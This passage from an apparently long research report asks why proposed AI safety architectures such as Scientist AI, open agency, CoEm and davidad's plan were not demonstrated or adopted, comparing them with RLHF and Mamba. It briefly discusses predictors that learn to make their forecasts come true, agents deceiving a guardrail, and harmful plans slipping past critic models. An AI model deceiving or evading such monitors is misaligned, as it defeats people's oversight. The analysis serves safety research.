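If the company has set the limit at 1, the guardrail blocks the deletion.

This works only if the predictor is honest. If developers rewarded it for what happened after its forecasts, it might learn to make those forecasts come true. LawZero therefore wants to train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. The predictor could still forecast those effects, and separate code that people can inspect would determine what to do about them.

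Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, made a mathematical case for this design. They group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share. Then

probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

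They expect R to be tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to help cause a catastrophe. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards the predictor for doing so. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were 100 million, the limit would be 10%, which is not reassuring. The formula is useful because it shows what researchers would need to estimate, but the argument that both numbers are small is still informal.

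This proof, like one about davidad's world model, could miss the solar panels because it measures danger against the best predictions the available data would support, not against the real world. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built around the predictor from their guarantee. They give requirements for separating claims from facts in the data, but not a finished algorithm for doing it.

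LawZero has published more theory than measurements of a working Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's rather promotional article *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to show its first working products in 2027. No one has yet published a comparison of a complete Scientist AI with an ordinary language model doing the same guardrail job. A fair comparison would need to include harmful actions by agents trying to deceive the guardrail.

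Bengio seems to agree with much of this report's hypothesis. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he wants to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies will pay to train it at the scale of the leading models. He also thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. A small prototype could therefore attract money without showing that the full-sized system would work. LawZero had already raised about $30m, so Scientist AI, like ARIA's programme, received some money before the demonstration.

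### Evidence without adoption

Debate is the clearest case of an idea that had favourable evidence but did not become a known part of production training. Process supervision did even better in a comparison with rewarding final answers, but DeepSeek tried it and chose the latter. Factored cognition also produced measured gains and is still used in Elicit's product, but the leading developers did not adopt it as an alternative to training models end to end.

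## Was the missing demonstration a cause or a symptom?

A proposal can lack both a demonstration and users because nobody knows how to build the system. In that case, funding a prototype would only reveal the problem sooner. The missing demonstration was a cause only if a successful one would have changed what companies did. At least five other explanations fit much of the same history.

### The rival explanations

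| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody had demonstrated the proposals | Ideas with good comparisons spread, and ideas without them don't |
| Replacing a way of building AI is harder than adding a step to it | Additions spread on modest evidence, while replacements fail even with strong evidence |
| Companies adopt what helps them sell products | Adoption follows commercial value, whatever the effect on safety |
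| The proposals were too vague to build | Outsiders build the detailed proposals and only discuss the vague ones |
| The authors withheld details | Open proposals do better than secret ones |
| The baseline moved too fast for a small team | Teams start work, then drop it as ordinary models improve |

These explanations overlap. Everett Rogers, an American sociologist who published his theory of how innovations spread in 1962, listed five attributes that help to separate them. *Influence of Culture on e-Government Acceptance in Saudi Arabia* (2013) gives his definitions, which in brief are:

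- Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces.
- Compatibility is how well it fits the needs, experience and values of the people who might adopt it.
- Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use.
- Trialability is how far people can experiment with it "on a limited basis".
- Observability is how visible its results are to others.

A demonstration mostly lets people try a proposal and see its results, and it is also how they discover a relative advantage. It doesn't make the proposal more compatible with existing methods. If companies rejected these proposals because they would have had to replace their training methods, even an excellent demonstration would not have removed the main obstacle. Vagueness makes a proposal hard to understand and impossible to try, and secrecy makes its results hard to observe. When existing systems improve quickly,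 a proposal's relative advantage shrinks while the team is still building it.

RLHF does well on all five attributes. davidad's plan does badly on most of them, because somebody has to write a world model, train a controller and produce a proof before anyone sees a benefit. A company could try the open agency model cheaply with models it already owns, but nobody can observe the approach's main benefit, which is that an accident doesn't happen.

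Computer security has the same difficulty. *A Conceptual Model for the Organisational Adoption of Information System Security Innovations* (2017) cites earlier work that links trials to adoption because a trial reduces a buyer's uncertainty, and assumes that the link also holds for security products. *Modelling user behavior towards smartphones and wearable technologies* (2024) reports the criticism that Rogers's theory doesn't connect an innovation's properties to the attitudes people form about it. Rogers's list is therefore more useful as a set of questions than as a way to predict adoption.

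### Ten ideas compared

In the table, an idea counts as specified if an outside team could have built it from the published description, and as demonstrated if somebody compared it with a baseline on the same tasks, even if they didn't measure cost or safety. It counts as addable if a developer could add it to an existing model or its training. Several entries are judgement calls.

| Idea | Specified | Demonstrated | Addable | Commercially useful | Adopted |
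| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAIS | No | No | Partly | Partly | No, as a programme |
| Open agency model | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| OAA | Partly | No | No | Not against uncertified rivals | No |
| CoEm | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constitutional AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process supervision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for maths | Unclear |
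| Debate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet | No known use |
| Factored cognition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for research | By Elicit |
| Scientist AI | Partly | No | Partly | Perhaps | No, still in development |

Secrecy is the easiest general explanation to rule out. Conjecture withheld technical details, but Drexler and davidad published their ideas openly and had no more success.

Vagueness remains a possible explanation, but the table can't separate it from the lack of a demonstration because the same five ideas have a "yes" in both columns. This overlap is expected, since a system has to be described before anyone can test it. ARIA came closest to separating the two when it turned davidad's sketch into a detailed programme, but it then cancelled the comparison, so the extra detail didn't lead to a demonstration.

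Adding to existing methods rather than replacing them also remains a condition for success, but it isn't sufficient. Both clear successes added to training that companies already did. A developer could have added debate or an open agency to existing models too, but none is known to have done so for a product.

Commercial value is most useful for explaining what happened after a demonstration. Debate, which addresses a problem most customers don't have yet, had good results but no known use in production. But commercial value can be hard to see in advance. RLHF started with simulated robots and Atari games. Evidence that it improved answers to customers' prompts came years later, when hired labellers compared InstructGPT with GPT-3. An idea may look commercially useless partly because nobody has tested it on anything a customer wants.

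The idea that improving AI models overtake prototypes fits OAA well, because ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as a reason for changing direction. It explains little about CAIS, because nobody had started a prototype for better models to overtake.

Ten cases are too few to settle the question. If demonstrations made no difference and two of the ten ideas succeeded at random, both would be among the five demonstrated ideas 22% of the time (10 of the 45 possible pairs). Counting Elicit's use of factored cognition as a third success lowers the figure to 8%, and counting process supervision as a fourth lowers it to 2%. The strength of the pattern therefore depends on whether these two doubtful cases count as successes.

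Even the 2% would mean little, because the cases aren't a random sample. They were chosen by outcome, with the architecture proposals included because they stalled and RLHF because it didn't. Ideas that companies adopted without any comparison are missing. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a company that already expects to use an idea has a reason to pay for the experiment. Anthropic, for example, both tested and adopted Constitutional AI.

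### How Mamba challenged the Transformer

Researchers also propose new architectures for reasons unrelated to safety, and one of these architectures, which is not in the table, provides a check. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, a network design from 2017. A Transformer's central operation, attention, compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. The model must also store data about every earlier token while it writes.

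Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, proposed a network with no attention at all. It carries a summary of fixed size, called a state, from one token to the next. In simplified form,

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t x_t and y_t = c_t h_t,

where x_t is the current input, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. Earlier networks of this type used the same a, b and c for every token, so they couldn't keep a name and ignore a filler word. In Mamba these values depend on the token. On a test of copying certain tokens from a sequence and ignoring the rest, this change alone raised accuracy from 18% to 97%.

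Gu and Dao then trained models with about 125 million to 1.3 billion weights and published scaling curves, which show how prediction improves as computing power increases. They compared Mamba with the GPT-3 design and the strongest Transformer recipe they knew of. Mamba matched the stronger baseline and generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size. A version with 2.8 billion weights averaged 63.3% on a set of standard tests, compared with 59.1% for Pythia, a Transformer of the same size trained on the same data, and 61.7% for a Pythia more than twice as large. Gu and Dao also released their code and trained models so other researchers could check the claims.

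The leading developers didn't switch to pure Mamba. A fixed-size state has to leave things out, and networks without attention are worse at recalling details from much earlier in a text. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models, some with only fixed-state layers and others that also had attention layers. Recall improved considerably with more attention layers, and the paper recommended one for every three to six fixed-state layers. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reported scaling curves on which such hybrids consistently outperformed models that used attention alone.

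One of the cleanest comparisons came from Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*. They took an existing Transformer with 7 billion weights, replaced three quarters of its attention layers, and kept the data and training almost the same. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, with 49% fewer tokens. They also trained smaller models, with up to about 1 billion weights, and fitted the curve

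L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the average prediction penalty, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the penalty that would remain however large N and D became. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the Transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. To make the last term equally small, the Transformer needs

(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as many tokens. Curves fitted to the small models predicted the 7-billion-weight hybrid's penalty to within 0.3%. A company could thus learn a lot about an expensive model from cheap ones.

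Even so, Merrill and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on whether hybrids justified the cost and risk of switching. Developers of open models have been moving towards them anyway. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified publicly documented releases by design. Hybrids made up none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from the first nine months of 2026. These counts include models that only mix long-range with short-range attention, but at least five of the eleven leading open-weight models they examined in September 2026 combined attention with layers that carry a fixed-size state. The Chinese company MiniMax, however, switched from a hybrid back to full attention.

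The chip company NVIDIA uses Mamba layers in its models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a hybrid with 550 billion weights, of which 55 billion are active for each token, and the company followed it in October with *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives the commercial reason, which is that a Mamba layer needs only a constant amount of memory while the model generates text. Research on the original idea continues, and *Mamba-3* (2026) reports strong results for the architecture both alone and in hybrids.

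Developers changed the core of the network when they adopted Mamba, which rules out the crudest version of the argument about replacement. But they kept some attention layers and most of their existing methods for training and post-training. These hybrids also needed less compute to process long texts. The case therefore has the same problem as the table, because a good demonstration, a partial replacement and a commercial benefit all came together.

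### What a safety architecture could plot

Demonstrating a safety architecture would take two curves, one for performance and one for safety, each plotted against the full cost per task, including human review. The curves could compare an open agency with a single model on the same budget.

| Budget per task | Tasks completed, single model | Tasks completed, open agency | Planted harmful plans carried out, single model | Planted harmful plans carried out, open agency |
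| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 40% | 28% | 30% | 20% |
| $10 | 60% | 54% | 30% | 9% |
| $100 | 75% | 73% | 30% | 4% |

A company that saw only the first row would probably lose interest, because the open agency completes far fewer tasks and still carries out a fifth of the harmful plans. The case is much stronger with all three rows, because the alignment tax falls from 12 percentage points to 2 while the safety advantage grows. Anthropic found a similar pattern with RLHF, which had a clear tax on small models and little or none on large ones.

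The builders should repeat the test with stronger and weaker models, because testing at a fixed budget could hide the most worrying result, that stronger planners get more harmful plans past equally strong critics. In that case, the design would become less reliable as more capable models made it more important.

Safety is also harder to plot than prediction, because serious failures should be rare, whereas Gu and Dao got a measurement from every token of their test text. To be 95% confident that its system carries out a harmful plan less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, since 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05. At $100 per attempt, one point on the curve would cost $300,000. Planting harmful plans makes the test much cheaper, but a planted plan may be easier to spot than one a capable model has tried to disguise.

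### The hardware lottery

A good design can also lose because the available machines don't suit it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it fits existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms decades before deep networks became practical, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplications involved. Graphics chips, designed for video games, were good at them. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

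Once an approach succeeds, companies design chips around it, which makes unusual approaches slower by comparison. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a computer vision design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about generative AI, where hardware built for Transformers could lead developers to neglect other ways of generating text.

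Gu and Dao faced this problem when they let a, b and c vary with the token, which ruled out a mathematical shortcut that had made earlier networks of this type fast. They wrote a new algorithm that keeps the largest intermediate results out of the chip's slower memory. Without it, Mamba might have been too slow to compete, whatever its other merits.

The hardware lottery explains much less about the safety architectures. An open agency and a Tactics program both run on the same chips as the language models they use. davidad's checking program might have benefited from different hardware, but nobody had built a version and found that hardware made it too slow.

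Hooker's account of software fits these proposals better. It describes how LISP and Prolog, two popular programming languages, suited rule-based AI and made neural networks awkward to write. By 2023, researchers could train a language model with mature, free tools, but anyone who wanted a verified model of an electricity grid had to develop many of the tools first. ARIA and Conjecture both put much of their effort into tools before they could test their larger claims.

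Hooker acknowledged that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded with different hardware. The same is true of software, so supporters of a failed proposal can nearly always blame the tools.

### Two years against a moving baseline

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months.

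If the horizon doubles every d months, a project that lasts 24 months ends with a baseline whose horizon has grown by a factor of

2^(24/d).

That is about 11 for d = 7 and 64 for d = 4. If the best model can do one-hour tasks when the project starts, the finished prototype has to compete with a model that can do tasks of about 11 or 64 hours.

The real figures for 2023 to 2025 fall between the two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts the horizon of GPT-4, released a few weeks after Conjecture and Drexler published their proposals, at about 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3, which OpenAI released about two years later, at around 110 minutes. The two estimates come from different versions of METR's tasks, but they suggest roughly 27-fold growth.

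At these rates, delay sets a system back more than inefficiency does. A safer system that is ready on the same day as the baseline but has half its horizon is one doubling behind, or four to seven months. A system that took two years to build and only matches the baseline its team started with is two years behind. Conjecture expected CoEm to be both slower to build and less powerful.

This is less serious for an architecture built around existing models. A team that uses a commercial model for its planner and critics can switch to a better one when one comes out. It still has to repeat its measurements, because critics that caught one model's bad plans may miss another's. A team that trains its own models has to compete with a much larger company's next release. ARIA worried about this for the organisation it planned to fund.

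Good checks could also be worth months of progress. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that if models complete a task half the time now, they should complete it 80% of the time two doublings later, which takes 14 months at the seven-month rate. A set of critics that raised success from 50% to 80% on the same tasks would give a developer that reliability 14 months early, or eight months early at the four-month rate.

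Time horizons are a narrow measure, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyses METR's data and questions how useful the horizons are for measuring AI's abilities. They are based on 228 software tasks, and the length of task a model can complete doesn't show whether its plans are safe. More capable models might carry out harmful plans more often, which would make the safety baseline easier to beat even as the performance baseline became harder to beat.

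### Would a good result have changed anything?

RLHF is the best evidence that a demonstration might have made a difference. Christiano's team ran cheap early experiments to answer researchers who thought human feedback was impractical, and could do so before customers wanted the method. The proposed test of the critics in Drexler's design would also have been cheap. In 2023 nobody had measured how well those critics performed, so poor performance could not have been the reason anyone rejected the design.

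The missing demonstration may instead have been a symptom, since people who can describe a system precisely usually manage to build a small one. Gu and Dao, two academics, could write their new layer as a short algorithm, and Christiano's team could write the loss for its reward model in a line. Drexler had left open how anyone would build the services in CAIS, and Conjecture announced CoEm without a worked example. For those two proposals, the missing demonstration looks mostly like a symptom of missing detail. Missing detail is less of an excuse for the open agency model, because its critic components were specific enough to test.

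Debate supports the same side for a different reason, since it has favourable evidence but no known use in products. Demonstrating that a method works doesn't create a need for it.

### Designs for a world with enforced limits

Some supporters of these architectures would reject the comparison with scaled models. In 2023, a former Conjecture intern setting out the company's reasoning said that most safety researchers try to keep the alignment tax low because AI companies would otherwise ignore them. CoEm dropped that requirement. It was designed for a world in which governments would control how developers build advanced AI and stop anyone from building a more competitive but unsafe system elsewhere. The intern put davidad's architecture among the few others designed for such a world.

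On this view, judging CoEm by whether it can beat GPT-4 is like judging a speed limiter by whether it makes a lorry faster. A low alignment tax matters mainly when companies can refuse the safer method. If a law required all of them to use it, a system that did half as much could still be a good choice. Researchers who only consider methods that today's companies would accept may miss the only ones that are safe enough.

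This is a good argument against using the strongest available model as the baseline. If governments limited the computing power used in training, the right baseline would be the best scaled model developers could still legally build. That baseline would improve much more slowly, so a two-year project would have a fair chance of finishing before its results were out of date.

Limits wouldn't remove the need for the other measurements. A regulator choosing between a limited language model and a CoEm would have to know what the CoEm cost to run and whether engineers could predict what it was unable to do. According to the intern's account, the project's short-term goal was to show that bounded systems were feasible.

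The evidence would also be useful before any limits existed. A government deciding whether to give up the most powerful AI will want to know what it can have instead. In davidad's model of an international agreement, the result depended on what countries and companies believed about the cost and delay of the safer approach. A working system that kept a good share of the benefits could make them more willing to agree.

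Enforcement might also be incomplete. One reader of the intern's account asked what would happen if most developers switched to more interpretable AI but a few kept using black boxes. People might then need the safer systems to help detect those developers or defend against what they built, so the safer systems' performance would matter again. How much it mattered would depend on how far those developers got before anyone stopped them.

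Supporters could still worry that an early benchmark would hurt CoEm's reputation. If Conjecture had reported that CoEm solved 60% of some set of tasks and GPT-4 solved 90%, critics might have quoted those numbers for years and ignored a good safety result. That would have been a reason to publish the safety result first, but Conjecture published neither result.
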